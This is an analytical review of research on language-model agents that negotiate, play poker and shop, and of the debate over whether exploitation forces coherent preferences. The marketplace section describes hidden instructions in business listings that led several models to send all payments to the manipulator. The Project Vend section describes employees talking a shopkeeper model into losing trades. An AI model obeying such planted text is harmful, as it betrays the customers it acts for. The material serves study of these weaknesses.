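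Kuhn poker has only twelve information sets, so a tester could have estimated the model's action frequencies at each one and calculated its exploitability. This would have been more informative than the win rates. The poker specialist won 48.5% of its poker games against Gemini, the same share as the instruction-tuned model.

### Rewarding a buyer for the price it gets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to buy products from another model. Each side had a private limit, the buyer's budget $B$ and the seller's cost $C$. If they agreed on a price $P$, the buyer's reward was

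$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, the buyer gets a reward of 0.1 for paying $48 and 0.75 for paying $35. Walking away earns 0, and proposing a price above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. In some training cases the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's budget, so the best choice was to leave.

The seller was a fixed copy of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that the buyer started from. Software intercepted any seller response that broke the seller's cost limit, so that the buyer would not learn to profit from the seller's arithmetic mistakes.

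At first, the buyer opened close to its full budget. Within 12 iterations of training it had learned to open very low, and between iterations 12 and 20 many negotiations ended in deadlock. Because deadlocks earn nothing, the buyer gradually learned to concede and to argue for its price. The program in *Deal or No Deal?* went through only the first half of this process. Its frozen partner nearly always agreed in the end, so training seldom penalised stubbornness. The Qwen3 seller was also fixed, but it refused often enough for the buyer to learn moderation.

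After training, the buyer captured significantly more of the surplus than leading models over ten times its size. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that its skill carried over to stronger sellers it had not faced in training, and that it remained effective against hostile sellers. The hostile sellers were ordinary models instructed to behave aggressively, and had not been trained to find the buyer's weaknesses.

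Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) show in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* what can happen when the reward does not account for bad deals. They first ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, with each model playing buyer and seller against every other. Binding offers were separate commands from messages, so the software could record exactly what each side had agreed to. The most successful model, which opened far from its limit and conceded gradually, had the highest share of the surplus and the highest rate of deals. The most accommodating model did worst on both measures as a buyer. Some models accepted prices beyond their own limits, or failed to leave when no price could suit both sides.

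Next, Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 models in two stages. Imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed leading model then restored the rate of deals but reversed part of the gain in surplus share. The researchers trace this to the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from accepting a deal at a loss. They recommend an explicit penalty for such losses and more varied opponents. The reward used by Liu, Chen and colleagues already includes a penalty of this kind.

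One improvement did carry over to opponents outside the training. After imitation, the models' results varied less between cheap and expensive items. Bergemann and colleagues infer that the models had learned to bargain in proportion to an item's value instead of memorising prices. The improvement came from copying examples, though, rather than from losing to an opponent.

An agent can fail to reach a deal without having made a mistake. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides have private price limits, no set of trading rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade if each side can refuse a loss and there is no outside subsidy. An agent that always reaches a deal is probably conceding too much, at least against an opponent who bargains hard.

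Two other studies test models against counterparts they did not meet in training. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) trained a model on dialogues that people preferred, all from a setting with a deceptive counterpart, then tested it in nine settings and against an unfamiliar seller based on DeepSeek-v3.2. The model learned by imitation, so it was not trained on its own losses. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller with a limited number of messages bargains with several buyers at once and learns from the surplus of its deals. The paper reports that the seller learned to probe buyers before committing itself and could still find profitable ones when their behaviour and budgets were unfamiliar.

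### What the later opponents could reveal

The five training experiments with the most detail differ in who the opponent was and what happened once training ended.

| Study | Opponent in training | Did the opponent learn? | Agent's reward | Opponents after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | imitation of human negotiators | no | points from the deal | people |
| Spooner and Savani | adversary that sets market conditions | yes, to reduce the agent's profit | change in wealth | a retrained adversary; other market conditions |
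| Liu, Yu and colleagues | the agent's current copy | yes | win, draw or loss | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3 seller that cannot sell below cost | no | share of the surplus, with a penalty for exceeding the budget | stronger sellers outside the training; hostile personas |
| Bergemann and colleagues | a leading language model | no | did not separate a bad deal from a sensible refusal | models outside the training |

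Only the market maker's later opponent learned to respond to the finished agent. The other opponents were people or models that happened to be available. Good results against them show that an agent didn't merely memorise its training partner, but they are much weaker evidence about the worst case, since KataGo also beat nearly everyone who had not studied it.

A language model that bargains as a buyer may have weaknesses that only a seller trained against it would find. For example, it might always raise its offer after the fourth refusal, or reveal something about its budget in how it phrases an objection. The method that trained the buyer could also train such a seller. A researcher would freeze the buyer, reward the seller for its share of the surplus, and measure how far the buyer's share falls.

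Bargaining is not zero-sum, so a new seller might earn more either by taking more from the buyer or by reaching deals that the old seller missed. The buyer's loss is therefore a better measure than the seller's gain. But as the scores in *Deal or No Deal?* show, an opponent can also reduce its partner's score by being stubborn, without gaining anything itself. A seller trained only to lower the buyer's score can refuse every deal, and even a skilled buyer could not prevent it.

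### Shopping in a simulated market

Companies already use language models to buy and sell, and some tests examine these models without training them on the results. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents order from agents for restaurants and building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches, asks questions, compares proposals and pays.

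An order is worth twice the average price of the requested items if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If the average price is $11, an agent that pays $10 gains $12 for its customer when the order is complete, but loses the $10 if the customer required live music and the restaurant has none.

When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. The models did worse with an ordinary text search, and worse still with longer lists of results. With a hundred results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they saw.

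Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received. First proposals won up to 100% of the orders, and third proposals often won almost none. In the least biased case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so these rates alone do not show a loss. But a business that knew about the habit could charge more and still win orders by answering faster than its competitors.

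In a separate test of manipulation, Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses descriptions with invented awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or hidden instructions telling the customer's agent whom to choose. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Invented awards and reviews also worked on the two smaller models.

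A model can therefore resist false claims and still choose badly. Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest to manipulate, but in some conditions it accepted the first proposal every time. Neither result shows what a determined opponent could achieve, because the researchers wrote only a handful of fixed texts and the businesses did not learn from their sales. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest next studying repeated interaction, including coordinated attacks.

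### A shop with real customers

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic, working with the firm Andon Labs, had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the model's instructions in a post also called *Project Vend*. The model was to generate profits by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through Anthropic's messaging system.

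The customers were Anthropic employees, and some of them deliberately tried to exploit the model running the shop. They goaded it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run such a business, although the model was good at finding suppliers.

Unlike the businesses in the simulated market, these customers adapted, and they could see which arguments worked on the shopkeeper. But the shop's losses did not change the model's weights. Profit was only a goal in its instructions.

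The company's later version of the shop used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and more tools, and it expanded to New York and London. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the shop finally made a profit but that people could still manipulate it. Several things changed at once, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change. A shop can also profit from ordinary customers while still being exploitable by the few who try to cheat it.

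### Losses nobody measured

None of these experiments measured inconsistent preferences, though some of their results look similar. A shopkeeper model that buys a tungsten cube from a supplier and sells it for less ends up with no cube and less money than it started with. It accepted both trades, so the sequence fits the definition of a money pump. But a customer talked to the model between the trades, and it might have refused the sale without that conversation. The loss shows that the customer could change the model's mind, but not that its preferences among cubes and money were already circular.

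The preference for first proposals is also ambiguous. An agent whose choice depends on the order of the offers could choose A over B one day and B over A another. It would lose money that way only if it paid to exchange one for the other and then paid to change back, but the agents in the simulated market could not trade what they had bought.

*AI Revealed Preferences* looked for circular choices in language models, but nobody profited from the cycles it found. In a direct test, a trader would offer an agent a series of exchanges among the same few products, each for a small fee. The trader would describe each product the same way every time and make no arguments. If the agent ended up with the product it started with and less money, neither poor bargaining nor persuasion could explain the loss. Researchers could then train the agent on those losses and check whether it also refused exchanges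 the trader had never offered it.

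## What unexploitable play shows about coherent preferences

A trader who charges an agent for going round in circles is an exploiter, just like the program that learned to surround KataGo's stones. Training against such a trader might make the agent's preferences consistent. Many people who write about AI safety expect ordinary training to do this to any sufficiently capable system, even if nobody sets up the trader. Their inference has three premises:

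1. If an agent does not rank its options by expected utility, someone can make it lose for certain through a series of bets or trades.
2. During training, agents meet exploiters, or situations with the same effect, and the losses lower their reward.
3. Training removes behaviour that lowers the reward, and the improvement carries over to new situations.

The conclusion is that capable agents will be coherent and will choose as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

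Coherent preferences don't guarantee unexploitable play. A player who always plays rock meets all of Nau and McCardle's standards of coherence and can still lose every round.

### What an inconsistent choice costs

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses several examples to support the link between inconsistency and loss. One adapts the Allais paradox, a pattern psychologists found in people's choices between gambles.

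| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| offered directly | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| offered only if a coin lands tails | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Most people choose A in the first row and B in the second. No utility function $u$ fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, B is better in the first row when $0.9\,u(\$5\text{m}) > u(\$1\text{m})$. The condition in the second row is the same inequality with both sides halved.

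Yudkowsky uses a switch that starts at A to show how a player with this pattern of preferences loses money. The player will get nothing if a coin lands heads, and whichever option the switch shows if it lands tails. Before the flip, the player faces the choice in the second row and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the player then faces the choice in the first row and pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

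What training would do about this depends on the reward. The table compares three ways of playing.

| Behaviour | Average winnings | Average paid to the person at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| moves the switch to B, then back after tails | $499,999.985 | 1.5 cents |
| leaves the switch at A | $500,000 | 0 |
| moves the switch to B and leaves it there | $2,249,999.99 | 1 cent |

If the reward is total money, the 1.5 cents hardly matter. Training will push the agent toward B for the extra $1.75 million, even if the agent began with a consistent preference for safety. If the reward counts only what the other person takes, the agent can stop the loss by never paying to move the switch. It can still choose A in the first row and B in the second whenever someone offers the gambles separately, so its preferences are as inconsistent as before.

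Yudkowsky concedes that his examples are intuitive arguments rather than proofs. He also stresses that they don't determine what an agent should want, since an agent with any consistent ranking avoids paying to end up back where it started. He concludes that expected utility is the obvious default guess about how a powerful AI will look to people who can't catch it harming its own interests.

### Poker training starts with a utility function

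Another of Yudkowsky's examples is closer to what happens in poker. Robert, a hospital administrator, has a fixed budget and cares only about how many lives he saves. He can buy a liver transplant that costs $1 million and saves one life, or dialysis machines that cost $100,000 and save three lives each. If he buys the transplant while the hospital could still use ten more machines, he saves one life with money that could have saved thirty.

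If Robert never misses a chance like this, his decisions will fit a single price per life. He will accept options that cost less per life and reject those that cost more, apart from options too large for his remaining budget. He need not have this price in mind, because the consistency follows from pursuing one fixed aim well in every decision.

In poker, the stakes are chips instead of lives. Training in Kuhn poker leads player 1 to bet with the king three times as often as with the jack, because any other ratio lets an opponent win more chips. The reward already makes two chips worth twice as much as one, so training adjusts how the agent acts with different cards to fit this payoff and has no preferences among outcomes to correct.

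An agent can have consistent preferences and still be exploitable. Suppose the pot holds one chip, and the opponent bets one more with either an unbeatable hand or a bluff. Calling wins two chips against a bluff and loses one otherwise, so a player who counts chips should call when the chance of a bluff is above 1/3. A cautious player who gives a gain of two chips only 1.5 times the weight of a loss of one should call only when the chance is above 0.4. If the opponent bluffs in 39% of its bets, the cautious player always folds and gives up an average of 0.17 chips per bet compared with calling.

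The cautious player is right to fold by its own standard, and no series of bets on these terms makes it lose for certain. It is exploitable only when someone else measures the result in chips. An exploiter would train the caution out of it, replacing one consistent set of preferences with another. Exploitability therefore measures how far an agent's play falls short of a payoff the designer chose.

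This also limits what training can show about incomparable outcomes. A reward assigns a number to every outcome, so an agent in training never has to choose between two outcomes that the reward leaves unranked. If the agent ends up ranking every outcome, the designer's scoring is a simpler explanation than pressure from exploiters.

### Inconsistencies that training doesn't reach

Even a trader who looks for circular preferences will find only some of them. Suppose an agent chooses among 100 products and has a separate, arbitrary preference for each of the 4,950 pairs. On average, a quarter of the 161,700 possible groups of three products, about 40,000, will form a cycle. After losing money on one cycle, the agent could reverse one of the three preferences involved and leave the other 4,949 unchanged. The reversal affects 97 other groups of three and may make some of them circular.

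The agent would learn much faster if it gave each product a score and chose the higher one. Its preferences could not then contain cycles, and correcting one score would affect 99 comparisons. Whether a loss teaches a general lesson depends on how the agent represents its preferences, which the loss does not determine. KataGo similarly learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general danger.

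Some losses don't affect the reward, so training doesn't correct them. A poker program gets no correction for mistakes in positions its opponent never leads to, and Anthropic's shopkeeper model sold tungsten cubes at a loss without any change to its weights. Rewarding a program for winning at chess also doesn't penalise inconsistent choices outside the game, such as choices among three job contracts.

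### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley reviews the results usually cited to link inconsistency to loss and argues that no theorem establishes that link.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four conditions. Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out preference cycles and some related patterns. Independence rules out the Allais choices. Continuity requires that small enough changes in probability don't reverse a preference. The theorem covers only what follows from these conditions, not whether violating them leads to losses.

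Dutch book theorems concern losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument behind his examples, comes closer. A policy for acting on observations is dominated if some alternative does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. The theorem establishes that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

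An agent that always chooses between two options can still have incomplete preferences. Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference, indifference and what he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either one once it contains an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none after somebody adds a dollar to the egg. This is a preferential gap, and it makes the person's preferences incomplete. No utility function can represent them, because it would have to give the egg and the album the same score, and the egg with the extra dollar would then score higher than the album.

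A trader can try to profit from the gap. The agent owns the egg and a dollar. The trader offers the album for both, then offers the egg alone for the album. The agent has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, so it might accept both trades and end up with only the egg.

Gustafsson calls this pump non-forcing because the agent could equally well refuse at each step. If it flips a coin at each offer, it loses the dollar for nothing one time in four. Also one time in four, it keeps the album, having given the trader an egg and a dollar for it.

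Thornley's rule removes even that risk. The agent remembers every option it has turned down and never chooses anything it likes less than one of them. The table shows the rule applied to four offers.

| Agent holds | Trader offers | Options turned down so far | Does the rule allow the trade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| egg and $1 | album | none | yes |
| album | egg | egg and $1 | no, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and $1 |
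| album | egg and $2 | egg and $1; egg | yes |
| egg and $2 | album with a torn page | egg and $1; egg; album | no, because the torn album is worse than the whole one |

If the agent accepts whenever the rule allows, it ends with the egg and $2, a dollar more than it started with, without having to decide whether the egg is worth more than the album.

If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, the rule never makes it act against its preferences. Suppose it holds $B$ and prefers $X$, but the rule forbids $X$ because the agent earlier turned down some $A$ that it prefers to $X$. By transitivity, it also prefers $A$ to $B$, so the rule would have kept it from holding $B$. This argument covers trades the agent can always refuse. Thornley proves the result for more general decisions, where turning back may be impossible, by also assuming that the agent knows which trades are coming and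 can predict its own later choices.

Following the rule requires memory. A language model that doesn't remember earlier conversations can't follow it across them, so the trader could offer the album in one conversation and the bare egg in the next.

### Do the gaps cost anything?

Gustafsson objects to the rule. When the trader offers the egg alone, the egg with the dollar is no longer available, so letting it influence the choice resembles the sunk cost fallacy. An agent with no preference between the album and the egg has no reason at that point to refuse the egg. Gustafsson concludes that the first trade was the mistake, and that a rational agent would have kept the egg and the dollar because it couldn't rule out making the second trade.

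Gustafsson and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Gustafsson asks what a rational agent must do, and defends completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements of rationality. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so the dispute over preferential gaps affects his whole case. Thornley asks what trained systems will do. An agent that refuses the first trade, an agent that remembers the egg and the dollar, and an agent that settles on a price for the album all lose nothing to this trader. Training on the trader's winnings therefore doesn't favour any of the three, however strong the philosophical objection to the second.

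Another worry is that the agent misses gains. John Wentworth once described an agent that prefers whichever of two pizzas it already has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades either for the other. He called its preferences harmless, although no utility function over toppings fits them. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he wrote that Nate had convinced him he was wrong and that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy.

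An agent that can't be exploited can still miss a gain. Suppose it has the egg and trades only for things it strictly prefers to what it has. This rule protects it from exploitation without any memory of past trades, because each trade leaves it with something it prefers. But if a trader offers the album for the egg and a dollar, and would then give the egg and $5 for the album, the agent refuses the first offer and never gets the second. It ends up with $4 less than it could have had, although no trader has taken money from it.

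If the agent knows both offers in advance, it can compare the final outcomes, rule out any that it likes less than another, and make the trades that lead to one of the rest. It then accepts the first trade as part of a plan, without ranking the egg above the album. The online discussion *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024) credits Sami Petersen with a reply to Wentworth showing that incomplete preferences need not leave an agent vulnerable.

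Whether training would penalise the cautious agent depends on what the reward includes. Training against an exploiter penalises only losses, whereas a regret-based method also penalises missed gains. Calculating regret requires a value for each outcome, so a designer would first have to decide how many dollars an album is worth. That decision would fill the preference gap before training began.

Rohin Shah, commenting on Thornley's essay, objected that a theorem about money pumps is easy to state. Suppose an agent has a fixed price $A(w_1, w_2)$ that it would pay to move from situation $w_1$ to $w_2$, where a negative price means it demands payment. If the agent never pays a positive total on any round trip, then whenever it pays to go from $w_1$ to $w_2$ and from $w_2$ to $w_3$, it must demand payment to go back to $w_1$. The professor who paid $20 for each of two contracts would have to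 ask for at least $40 to return to the first.

Thornley accepts the theorem but replies that it rules out only cycles and does not establish expected utility. Shah had also noted the theorem's assumptions, including that the agent has a price for every move and that its prices never change. By the end of the exchange, the two agreed on most of the substance and disagreed mainly about whether omitting the completeness assumption was a serious error in earlier writing.

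Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences for safety. An AI with complete preferences will usually prefer either that people press its shutdown button or that they don't, and it may act on that preference. An agent with a gap in its preferences between being shut down early and continuing would have no reason to spend resources to change the outcome in either direction. In a 2024 discussion, Thornley says that researchers dismissed this approach because they believed such agents must be exploitable. He adds that there may be other reasons to expect agents trained in the standard way to maximise expected utility.

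### Every behaviour maximises something

Shah's own criticism goes in a different direction. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018), he grants that a capable agent will look like an expected-utility maximiser and argues that this tells us almost nothing. For any way of behaving, one can write down a utility function that the behaviour maximises:

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would take action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

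A utility function can give an agent 1 at every step for behaving exactly as it does, and less for behaving in any other way. A robot that only twitches maximises such a function. Nobody can exploit the robot either, since it doesn't seem to want anything it could lose. The professor who pays the dean $60 to get back his original contract also maximises a utility function, if that function gives the highest score to the whole sequence of trades.

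People sometimes do value the sequence, so this is less of a cheat than it sounds. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who flew away and came home again. The customer is back where they started with less money, but doesn't mind because they wanted the trip. An observer who sees only the payments can't tell this customer apart from the professor.

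Training an agent with its final balance as the reward seems bound to remove any preference for circular trades, because paying for them lowers the agent's score. But this follows from the choice of reward, not from the coherence arguments. The same trades could help a travel agent program that was rewarded for satisfying its customer.

One contributor to the 2024 discussion defends the theorems by arguing that, although any system is efficient with respect to goals made up to fit it, few are efficient with respect to money, energy or other resources that people care about independently. The theorems have substantial content once someone specifies the resource, as the rules of poker do. For an AI system with broad abilities, someone would have to show that its training measured those resources.

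Shah accepts that people may well build agents with goals, and that there are plausible reasons to expect this. He argues only that intelligence and coherence aren't enough to establish it. AI Impacts describes a similar limit, which is that a creature is under no pressure to become coherent if its choices can't thwart any of its preferences.

The theorems also treat coherence as all or nothing. The same contributor knew of none that deals with approximate coherence. The theory for games is better developed. A bound on regret gives a bound on exploitability, and a nearly unexploitable program is known to play an approximate equilibrium. No comparable result shows that an agent that loses only a little to traders is close to maximising some utility function.

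### What tests of language models can show

The most direct evidence about language models is still the finding in *AI Revealed Preferences* that more capable models had fewer circular preferences on one set of questions. Part of that drop could come from less random answers. If a model picked at random between any two options, about a quarter of all groups of three options would look circular, even though the model had no underlying circular preference. A model that becomes less random will therefore show fewer cycles even if what it favours stays the same.

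Randomness can cost an agent money by itself. Another contributor to the 2024 discussion suggests that language models tuned on human ratings resemble an agent that values both expected utility and variety in its actions. Such an agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is the option's utility and $\tau$ sets how random its choices are. Suppose someone offers to exchange its product for another that it values equally, for a fee $f$. If it measures utility in dollars, it accepts with probability

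$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{f/\tau}}$$

With $\tau$ at $1, the agent accepts a five-cent fee 48.8% of the time, so a trader who makes 100 such offers collects $2.44 on average. The trader's most profitable fee is about $1.28, which the agent pays 22% of the time, for an average of 28 cents per offer. The agent's scores for the products are consistent throughout. The trader profits only on average, as a best response does in rock-paper-scissors, because the agent could refuse every offer.

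A tester could tell these cases apart by repeating the offers. A random agent pays about equally often in both directions around the cycle, while an agent with a circular preference pays mostly in one direction. Adding a small bonus to one product would help separate indifference from a preferential gap, because only an indifferent agent would then prefer that product. Running the same trades within one conversation and then across separate ones would show whether the model avoids losses by keeping track of what it gave up.

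None of the experiments with language models at bargaining, poker or matching pennies trained a model against a trader that exploits inconsistent preferences and then tested its preferences elsewhere. The trend in *AI Revealed Preferences* could therefore come from exploitation making models more coherent, or from models imitating consistent text, following instructions more reliably or answering less randomly. Distinguishing these explanations would take two copies of the same model, one trained against the trader and the other given the same amount of practice with honest offers. If only the first copy became more consistent about products that neither had traded, its losses to the trader would be the likely cause.
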